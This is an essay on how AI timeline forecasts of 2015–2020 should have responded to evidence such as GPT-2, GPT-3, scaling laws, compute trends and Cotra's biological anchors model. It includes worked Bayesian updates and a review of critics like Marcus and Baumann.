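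Gary Marcus, who had spent months testing GPT-2, published a fuller criticism in early 2020. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he praised its fluency and its ability to stay on topic without hand-written rules. But when he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each. It correctly continued "I grew up in Rome. I speak fluent" with "Italian", but gave "English" for someone from Hamburg. On a small set of reasoning questions that Marcus had written, it scored about 21%.

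Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The New Yorker that perfectly predicting the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus replied that understanding means working out what has happened in a story, and that people understand plenty of sentences they could never have predicted. He thought GPT-2 had failed despite enormous amounts of data and compute, so it was time to invest in other approaches. His examples were good evidence about GPT-2 but weaker evidence about a larger model, because GPT-2 still underfit its data.

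None of the three writers gave a date for AGI or said how far GPT-2 had shifted their expected date. The forum post *Implications of GPT-2* went further than most reactions. Its author would not have been surprised if a future version could imitate AI safety researchers well enough to help solve the safety problem, but gave no date either. One reader of Constantin's post moved towards a later date in response to GPT-2. This reader doubted that statistical models would ever manage reasoning, and worried that they were drawing attention away from methods that might. The median forecast of researchers surveyed in autumn 2019 also stayed near 2060.

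### How far the evidence should have moved a forecast

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a forecaster should have changed their estimate. One hypothesis is that scaling up pretraining, with larger networks, more data and further training on top, would lead to AGI without another major breakthrough. A forecaster might have given this a 10% chance before BERT, or odds of 1 to 9.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing results like BERT's and GPT-2's if the hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. With a ratio of 3, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25%.

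Turning this into a date takes further assumptions. Suppose that if the hypothesis is true, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty. If it is false, the chances are 1% and 5%. The probability of AGI within twenty years was then

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5% = 9.5%,

and after the update it is

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5% = 16.25%.

| Likelihood ratio | Scaled-up pretraining leads to AGI | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 20 years |
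|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no update) | 10% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 3.0% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.5% | 16% |
| 10 | 53% | 8.4% | 29% |

With a ratio of 3, AGI within twenty years becomes nearly twice as probable but remains unlikely. The effect also depends on how soon scaling would work. If AGI had only a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years under the hypothesis, perhaps because the necessary computers would take decades to build, the same update would raise the total probability only from 6.5% to about 8.8%.

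A low likelihood ratio was easy to defend in 2019. People who thought that pretraining would never produce reasoning could still expect more text and larger networks to produce more fluent writing and better test scores. GPT-2's summaries were barely better than randomly chosen sentences, and BERT had relied on shortcuts. If such results had a 90% chance under the hypothesis and 60% otherwise, the ratio would be 1.5.

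The argument for a high ratio is that GPT-2's range was surprising. Few sceptics in 2017 would have predicted that a network trained only to guess the next word would answer questions about a passage better than several systems built for that purpose. Even fewer would have predicted that making the network larger would by itself improve results on almost every task. If such results had a 50% chance of appearing by early 2019 under the hypothesis and only a 5% chance otherwise, the ratio is 10.

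That 5% seems too low. Trinh and Le's language models and the first GPT had already shown in June 2018 that learning to predict text could teach a model more than grammar, so a forecaster could expect more such results without believing that scaling would lead to AGI. BERT and GPT-2 also used the same network design and similar ideas, so giving each a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplying them to get 9 would have counted much of the evidence twice. A combined ratio between 2 and 5 was reasonable, which raises a probability of 10% to between 18% and 36%.

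People who agreed about the ratio could still reach very different probabilities. With a ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% moves to 3%, and someone who starts at 30% moves to 56%. Much of the dispute between Alexander and Marcus was about this starting point. Alexander found it plausible from the beginning that prediction could lead to intelligence, because of his theory of the brain. Marcus doubted it because he believed that minds need built-in ways of representing objects, space and time.

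### GPT-3

OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 in May 2020. Like GPT-2, the model learned to predict the next word, but it had 175 billion weights and much more training text. It scored 81.5 on the conversational reading test without examples and 85 with a few, compared with GPT-2's 55. It scored 39 on French-to-English translation, compared with GPT-2's 11.5, though its training text also included far more French. On LAMBADA it reached 76% without examples and 86% with them, so accuracy had not levelled off near 72%.

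The main new finding was how well a very large model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. OpenAI had given GPT-2 examples of translation and question answering, but the results were poor. GPT-3 used examples successfully on many more tasks, and larger versions generally benefited more from them. With examples, the largest version added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion weights, eight times the size of GPT-2, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Marcus's trophy question had seemed to expose a basic inability to add, but making the model larger solved this narrow form of the problem.

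GPT-3 still had other weaknesses. It got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It did only slightly better than chance on a difficult test of whether one sentence implies another, the kind of task McCoy's team had studied. Davis and Marcus published a new list of its reasoning failures that August.

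GPT-3 tested the scaling hypothesis better than GPT-2 had, because people had disagreed beforehand about what a much larger model would do. In February 2019, OpenAI had predicted further gains, while sceptics could reasonably have expected the gains to fade. If a forecaster had put the probability that scaled-up pretraining leads to AGI at 25%, and gave GPT-3 another likelihood ratio of 3, that probability rose to 50%. Under the same assumptions about dates, the forecaster's probability of AGI within the next twenty years was then 27.5%.

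## Compute growth and scaling curves known by 2019

Forecasters in 2019 had better measurements of scaling than the results from GPT-2's four sizes. In December 2017 Baidu published a large study of how error falls as training data grows, and in May 2018 OpenAI published a chart of how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. These were the strongest evidence against long timelines by 2019, but some careful readers thought they also gave reasons to expect a slowdown.

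### Error as a power of the amount of data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks to translate, predict text, classify images and recognise speech. For each task they took random portions of the training set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that did best on each portion. The experiments took the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics chip. In every task, error fell along a power law:

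error = *α* × *m*^*β*,

where *m* is the number of training examples, *α* is a constant and *β* is a negative exponent. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^*β*. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the result is a straight line with slope *β*.

Most theoretical work had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues measured values between about −0.07 and −0.35, which means that error falls much more slowly as data grows. Halving the error requires 2^(1/|*β*|) times as much data, where *β* is the exponent. That is about 7 times as much for an exponent of −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much for −0.07.

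| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Hestness and colleagues found nothing, including better network designs, that made error fall faster as data grew. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and so did two for recognising speech. A different training algorithm lowered the whole error curve for predicting characters by about 5% but did not make it steeper.

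The straight line has limits in both directions. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. With more data, error must eventually level off, because some labels are wrong and nobody can predict every next word. None of the real tasks had reached that point.

Optimists could point out that improvement had become predictable. The Baidu team wrote that advances in network design often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can plan to collect more data and buy more chips. Forecasters who believed that AGI needed several breakthroughs now had evidence of steady progress without any. Pessimists could point to the bottom rows of the table, where the slopes were shallowest for language, which seemed the most promising source of common sense.

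### Targets that needed a thousand times more data

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), three members of the Baidu team, used these slopes to estimate what ambitious accuracy targets would require. They based the target for each task on expert opinion and earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. For images, the target was to cut the share of wrong first guesses from 19.4% to 5%. At the slope for images, this would take (19.4 ÷ 5)^(1/0.309), or about 80 times as much data.

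| Task | Data needed | Model size needed | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Image classification | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |
| Predicting words | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Predicting characters | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |

The times in the last column are less daunting than they look, because training can use many chips. For the word model, the team estimated that a more efficient design and 2,048 chips would reduce one pass from 84 years to about a week.

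The size of the projected models was not an obstacle either. The word model would need about 24 billion weights and 77 billion words of training text. GPT-3, a year later, was about seven times as large and trained on roughly three times as much text. The Baidu projections assumed recurrent networks, which read one word after another and are hard to divide among chips. Transformers process all the words of a training passage at once, which makes their training much easier to divide among many chips.

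The 36,000-fold figure was also less discouraging than it looked, because useful progress did not require halving the error. In word prediction, the error is the logarithm of perplexity, so halving it means reducing perplexity to its square root, for example from 37.5 to 6.1. The largest GPT-2 model's error on Wikipedia text was only 21% lower than the smallest's, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 17 percentage points higher. So small reductions in prediction error could accompany large gains in ability. But nobody in 2019 had the curve needed to forecast AGI, one relating prediction error to the share of human jobs a model could do.

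Researchers also learned to predict results before paying for them. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, described error with a formula whose main part is

*a*/*n*^*α* + *b*/*m*^*β* + *c*,

where *n* is now the amount of data, *m* is the number of weights and *c* is the error that remains however large both become. If only the model grows, the data term stays put and progress stalls, so both have to grow. The team fitted the formula to networks with up to a sixteenth of the weights and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of full-sized ones. On ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia text, the predictions were off by less than 5% on average. This was a short extrapolation compared with the one an AGI forecaster had to make.

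### A 300,000-fold increase in six years

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training well-known systems. For the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, now usually called AlexNet, the calculation was

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations.

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and addition separately, and the factor of 3 covers running the network and working out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as many operations as running it. The total is about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. AlphaGo Zero, five years later, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

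That is an increase of more than 300,000 times, or 18 doublings at 3.4 months each. The two-year doubling usually associated with Moore's law would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. In an addendum covering systems back to 1959, training compute roughly followed the two-year rate until 2012. Faster chips explained part of the change, but it came mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

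OpenAI did not claim that the trend would last, but concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. Its researchers noted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But they thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they saw room for several more years of growth.

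### Carey's calculation

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute used for the largest AI experiments. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute use was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every four to twelve years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

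The richest possible buyer was the US government, which had spent about 1% of a year's national income on the Manhattan Project. The same share in 2018 was $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. At Carey's rates, costs would reach that level in five to six years, though his formula has a small error and the correct range is 4.5 to 5.5 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion would reach its limit about a year earlier. Specialised chips that were a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. The trend could therefore last between 3.5 and 10 years, unless AI made the economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

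Carey then compared the compute available before that limit with three rough guesses at what AGI might need:

- **A human childhood.** Published estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain have a median of 10^18 operations a second. Running such a simulation for 18 years takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Under the lowest estimate of the brain's needs, AlphaGo Zero had already passed this milestone. Under the highest, the trend would end long before reaching it.
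- **AlphaGo Zero's experience.** Machines learn more slowly than people, and AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of play. Simulating a brain for that long would take the trend another 14 months.
- **Evolution.** Simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, which was many decades away under any plausible trend.

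He thought the evolution milestone was too demanding, because human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm. He could not say whether AGI would come before or after the Go-based milestone. General intelligence probably needs more examples than a board game does, but a system could start with existing knowledge, as the original AlphaGo did.

Carey also offered a simpler test. Compute could grow by as much as it had from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero about once more before the trend became too expensive to continue. Anyone who thought AGI was further beyond AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was beyond AlexNet should therefore expect AGI to take more than six years. Many people would have thought it was further, but this was only an impression, since nobody had a scale for measuring either distance.

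### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might plausibly arrive soon. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a short post revised in February 2019, that the data could just as easily support the opposite view. He argued that if compute had grown much faster than people realised, each unit of growth had produced less progress than they thought, and such fast growth was also less sustainable.

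Someone who assumed in early 2018 that training compute doubled every two years would have attributed the progress since AlexNet to about three doublings. There had actually been 18, so each doubling had produced about a sixth as much progress as they thought. If spending then reached Carey's limit and growth returned to one doubling every two years, the progress that came from compute would slow about sevenfold.

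Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields usually interpret such trends this way. For example, when drug companies spend more and more on research but still produce new drugs at a steady rate, observers conclude that discovery is getting harder. He thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should explain why.

One argument is that AGI becomes feasible at a particular level of compute, perhaps close to the brain's, so faster growth would bring it sooner even if returns look poor on the way. Garfinkel found this hard to make convincing, because someone would have to estimate the level from independent evidence, show that growth would reach it before stopping, and show that having the compute was nearly enough to build AGI. Even if all of that were true, he thought, the OpenAI data might move the date from ten years away to five, but would add little to the probability that such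 a level existed.

The optimistic case was weak on how much additional compute would improve AI systems' abilities. OpenAI's chart measured only the compute used. The Baidu curves were better evidence, but they measured prediction errors on separate tasks. Forecasting AGI from the two required a guess about how low the error had to go.

### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation would keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. He drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This was satisfying and helped in the short run, but progress levelled off, and general methods that could use much more computation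 eventually did better. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could scale without limit.

Sutton's essay bears on the claim that people would have to analyse common sense before a machine could have it. If the pattern it described held, a forecaster should not have counted each piece of human knowledge as a separate breakthrough. Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people still did much of the work. For example, they designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, and they labelled the training data. GPT-2, released the month before the essay, supported Sutton, but AlphaStar's reliance on human games later that year supported Brooks.

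Sutton gave no date for AGI, and his argument is compatible with very different dates. Suppose AGI needed a million times AlphaGo Zero's compute, or about 20 doublings. This would take 40 years if compute doubled every two years, but less than six at OpenAI's rate.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

Weeks after the end of the period, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws for language models that covered data, model size and compute together. The laws were smooth power laws that held across many sizes of transformer, with some trends extending over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's exact shape mattered little. With compute used as efficiently as possible, prediction error scaled with compute to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the error by about 11%.

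"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (January 2020) confirmed the shallow slopes that Baidu had measured for language and gave developers a way to estimate how well a larger model would perform. The GPT-3 results that OpenAI published in May 2020 stayed close to the predicted line over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

However, Kaplan's team was wrong to recommend putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind showed that data should grow about as fast as model size. Its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla beat one with 280 billion weights that had been trained with the same compute but much less text. The early curves had therefore understated how good a model developers could train with a given amount of compute.

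### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to use compute to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which she began in 2019, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then when someone would be able to afford it.

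Her main estimate multiplies three quantities:

training compute = (operations per second of experience) × (seconds per lesson) × (number of lessons).

She used about 10^16 for the first, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She estimated the number of lessons from measured relations between a network's size and the data it needs. Her largest source of uncertainty was the length of a lesson, which she called the horizon. This is the time a system must act before it learns whether it did well. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every word, whereas someone running a company may wait years for it.

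Round numbers reproduce Cotra's range. With 10^15 lessons of one second each, the total is 10^31 operations. If each lesson lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds, the total is 10^38. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23. Cotra also gave some weight to other estimates, including ones based on the compute of a human lifetime and of all of evolution.

She also explained how models with short horizons could do useful work. To automate customer service, for example, a company could pretrain a model on web text, fine-tune it on transcripts of real calls, and then improve it with reinforcement learning from human ratings. She expected methods like this to automate or greatly speed up at least 5% of valuable human work. OpenAI used much the same sequence two years later to build ChatGPT.

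Cotra's median date was nonetheless around 2050, with a probability of about 15% by 2036. In the surveys, researchers gave similar figures for a different event, an 18% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2060. A forecaster could thus assume that existing methods needed only enough compute, not new breakthroughs, and still have a long timeline.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) shortened her timelines, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what would count as transformative, a higher chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and faster progress than she had expected.

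*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error in Cotra's model to its assumption about algorithmic progress. The model had effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them, growing 3.6-fold a year, but later measurements by the research group Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year, and the measured improvement was about 200%.

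The post puts the required growth in compute at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would take 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, and end in 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would take about 12 years and end in 2032. Cotra's median was later than both because she expected growth to slow. According to the post, putting the measured rates into a 2023 extension of her model gives a date of 2030.

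Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She adjusted this downwards because researchers can optimise directly for a well-defined test, which they cannot do for transformative AI. Her reasoning was reasonable, but the adjustment should have been upwards, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and efficiency has improved much faster on tasks at the limit of what models can do. This input is unlikely to explain the whole error, however, since Cotra's 2022 update rested largely on other changes.

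### What happened to compute after 2018

The trend on OpenAI's chart ended almost as soon as the company published it. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest run of the later period, used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a run with about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

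Carey was right that such growth could not last, but it ended long before spending reached the limit he calculated. GPT-3 probably cost between $5 million and $12 million, thousands of times less than he thought governments could afford. Companies had little reason to spend more until they had a product that could earn the money back. ChatGPT was such a product, and spending rose quickly after its release.

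Longer records also suggest a lower rate. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined a larger set of systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months among the largest models since 2015. The Epoch AI figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put recent growth at 3.6-fold a year, or a doubling every six and a half months.

Total compute is still lower than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. That is at most about 600 times what AlphaGo Zero used in 2017, an increase that would have taken less than three years on OpenAI's trend. It is also less than a fifth of Carey's median estimate for a human childhood, about 6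 × 10^26 operations, which the trend would have reached by early 2022. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for finding them. McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both helped measure the scaling laws in 2020, and they now emphasise algorithmic progress, which those laws held fixed.

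The Baidu results help to explain why algorithms mattered so much. On a shallow curve, a small downward shift has the same effect as a large increase in data. With an exponent of −0.066, a design that lowers the error by 10% is equivalent to using about five times the data. A series of such shifts can therefore replace an enormous increase in scale, although in 2017 the finding that better designs only shifted the curve sounded like a limitation.

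Much of the gain has come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public data and published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, the gains come to about 44 times in six years, or a little under 2 times a year, well below the 3 times a year that Epoch AI measured in leading models.

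Scale may account for some of that gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Such methods make the scaling curve steeper, an effect that Hestness and colleagues looked for in 2017 and did not find.

There is no sign yet that the curves have levelled off. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction error on the company's own code for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. Growth in compute along a fixed curve could hardly produce such a sudden change.

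OpenAI's chart showed a doubling every 3.4 months, or slightly more than tenfold growth each year. This is close to the 10.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in effective compute, which the chart did not measure. A forecaster who extrapolated the chart in 2018 would have greatly overestimated the number of chips in use and the money spent on them, but would have been roughly right about the growth of effective compute. The match was luck, because the chart left out algorithms and there was little evidence on how fast they were improving until 2020.

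## How people argued from these limits to dates

Cotra could turn a compute requirement into a date because she also estimated how fast compute would grow. People who argued from the limits of deep learning usually had no similar estimate of how fast those limits would be overcome. To get a date from a list of things that AI systems can't do, a forecaster has to assume how quickly researchers will find solutions and whether each limit needs its own solution. Few people stated these assumptions between 2015 and 2019, although their dates depended heavily on them.

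### Missing ingredients

In "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues listed human abilities that neural networks lacked. Infants have some grasp of how objects move and what other people want. Older children explain events by their causes, build new ideas out of familiar parts, and use what they know to learn the next thing faster. One example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, the neural network DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have to train again.

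Marcus (2018) listed ten limits in *Deep Learning*, published that January. He wrote that deep learning needed too much data, coped badly with new situations, had no natural way to represent nested structures such as a clause within a sentence, and struggled to infer what a text leaves unstated. It was opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, could not inherently tell causes from correlations, and worked best in a world that stays the same. People could not fully trust its answers, and engineers found it hard to build dependable products with it.

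Marcus traced many of these problems to neural networks' failure to generalise outside the range of their training examples, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. They learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network output 14 (1110), because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Marcus thought the networks of 2018 still had this problem. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with other techniques, such as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

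Neither paper contains a date for AGI. The simplest way to supply one is to assume an average time for solving each problem. Suppose it is ten years, and that a solution is equally likely to come in any year. The forecast then depends on how the ten problems are related:

| | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are symptoms of one problem | 63% | 86% | 7 years |
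| Ten separate problems that researchers tackle at the same time | 1% | 23% | 27 years |
| Ten separate problems, each of which has to wait for the one before | under 0.001% | 0.005% | 97 years |

The median wait ranges from 7 to 97 years across the rows, even though the list and the pace of discovery are the same in each. Marcus's paper doesn't establish which row is right, and his diagnosis partly supports the top one, so someone who agreed with all ten of his criticisms could still have expected AGI soon.

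He did offer some evidence about pace. In a 2012 article for *The New Yorker*, he had complained that deep learning could not represent causes, acquire abstract ideas such as "sibling", draw logical inferences or use abstract knowledge. Five years later, he wrote that many of these concerns remained valid. Suppose researchers had solved none of the four problems in that time. If the problems were separate, the chance of this would be 14% if each took ten years on average and 67% if each took fifty, so the lack of progress would be fairly good evidence for the slower pace. If all four were symptoms of one problem, the chances would be 61% and 90%, and the lack of progress would be only weak evidence.

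Marcus could also point to worried researchers within the field. He quoted François Chollet of Google, who thought that progress in vision and speech had reached diminishing returns in 2016–2017. Geoffrey Hinton had told an interviewer that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, mainly because it depended on labelled data. His worry was a good reason to expect that something had to change, but it didn't show that the change would take decades.

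In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, described how people usually got from lists of such limits to a number of years. He imagined someone who says that human-level AI requires hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a few other things, that nobody is close to solving any of them, and that human-level AI must therefore be at least 20 years away. Muehlhauser had never seen anyone base the last step on much more than gut feeling. He admitted reasoning this way himself when he confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years.

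He noticed in conversation that when he persuaded people that one part of their reasoning was wrong, such as how much weight to give to past failed forecasts, their overall date for AGI rarely changed. He concluded that their stated reasons might never have produced the date, and suspected that the same was true of his own.

### Extrapolating from recent progress

Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of future suffering at s-risks.org, made a more explicit argument. His essay *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) disputes the claim that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. If AGI were that close, he argued, there would be ground-breaking results all the time, such as a program that learns one game and can then play many others well. The last result that some people considered ground-breaking was AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and he didn't find even that exceptional.

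He saw little reason to expect progress to speed up. AI could hardly accelerate research before it was highly intelligent. Technologies that attract a lot of investment usually improve smoothly, as the top speed of cars did. More money would not help much if talented researchers were scarce. Excitement about AI was also already high and might soon fall. He concluded that the chance of AGI within ten years was no more than 1–2%.

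The strength of the evidence from two and a half years without a breakthrough depends on how often breakthroughs would occur if AGI were near. Suppose they come at random, averaging one a decade if AGI is more than ten years away and one a year if it is less than ten years away. The chance of seeing none in two and a half years is then 78% in the first case and 8% in the second. The likelihood ratio is about 9.5, which would cut a 10% probability of AGI within ten years to 1.2%, close to Baumann's figure. But if breakthroughs average one every two years when AGI is less than ten years away, the chance of seeing none rises to 29%, the ratio falls to 2.7, and the probability drops only to 4%.

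The argument therefore relies on breakthroughs being frequent before AGI and on people recognising them. Baumann was looking for a system that could apply what it had learned in one task to others. GPT had appeared in June 2018 and BERT that October, and both could do this for language tasks after some further training. Few people saw them as steps towards AGI at the time, so failing to count them was an ordinary mistake, but it shows how much the method depends on recognising the right results early.

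### "We don't know, so say 10%"

Baumann also answered people who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within the decade because nobody could know. He thought forecasters knew more than that, because they could look at rates of progress in AI and in technology generally. He also argued that the same reasoning would give a 10% chance to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. With thirty independent events of this kind, the chance of at least one happening within the decade would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%, but such events have not happened that often in the past.

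This is a good objection to picking 10% out of the air, but it doesn't show what an ignorant forecaster should say instead. One method uses only the number of years that people have tried and failed. Suppose a forecaster in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, gave success in the first year a chance of 1 in *N*. Under a standard rule for learning from repeated failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in (*N* + 1) after one failure, 1 in (*N* + 2) after two, and so on. After 62 failures, the chance of success within the next ten years is

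10 ÷ (*N* + 71).

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI within ten years, as of 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.8% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Baumann's 1–2% corresponds to a first-year chance between about 1 in 430 and 1 in 930, which is low but not unreasonable. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy later developed a fuller version that also accounts for growth in compute and the number of researchers. Holden Karnofsky's post *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* gives Davidson's central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A forecaster who ignored deep learning entirely could therefore have defended both a near-term probability well above Baumann's and a very long timeline.

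Baumann gave little weight to other people's opinions. Machine learning researchers gave early AGI a non-negligible probability in surveys but dismissed it in conversation. People who worked on AI risk took it more seriously, but they might have chosen that work because they already expected AGI soon. Readers of *Thoughts on short timelines*, the essay's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about how much this selection effect matters. One pointed out that people who thought about AI for 20 hours and lost interest would leave no record. The same reader added that plenty of people worried about AGI arriving in 30 or 50 years, so expecting it late did not make everyone stop talking about it.

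### A reader who said 20% by 2030

In the comments on Baumann's essay, one reader pointed to OpenAI's chart of compute growth. Another gave AGI at least a 20% chance by 2030 and at least 40% by 2040. He defined AGI as a system that performs at roughly human level on nearly all precisely specified cognitive tasks. He argued that natural selection had built the human brain in small steps, so intelligence was probably a collection of many abilities with no secret ingredient. Each seemed to improve with more compute, and he thought almost all the important progress had come in the past decade.

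He also offered to bet on nearer events. He expected that within ten years AI would summarise text, write news that readers could not reliably tell from a journalist's, solve high-school mathematics, and control a robotic hand at least as well as a small animal. A third commenter replied that he might accept all of this and still expect AGI late, because he thought coordinating the separate abilities was the hardest part. He suggested doing the whole job of a corporate executive as a better test. He also said he would be extremely impressed by a program that learned Atari games in about as many tries as a person, and would take it as evidence for shorter timelines. EfficientZero came close to this in 2021.

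Seven months later, the optimistic reader had changed his mind, although none of his predictions had failed. He now wrote that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that 75 years or more seemed plausible. He had learned that many benchmarks had been improving steadily for years, which made recent achievements look less special, and Baumann had persuaded him that a world close to AGI would look obviously different. In the same comment, he calculated that a project with several billion dollars could train a network with as many weights as the brain has connections.

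His predictions about language and mathematics came true well within the decade. He had judged the technology well, but he had no reliable way to get from that to a date for AGI, and he changed his date by decades when he read a different set of arguments.

### Past optimism and AI winters

Many sceptics argued from history. AI researchers had promised human-level machines before, the promises had failed, and funding had collapsed in an AI winter. Marcus warned that hype could bring on another.

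In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that the early optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach and then rapidly surpass human intelligence in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

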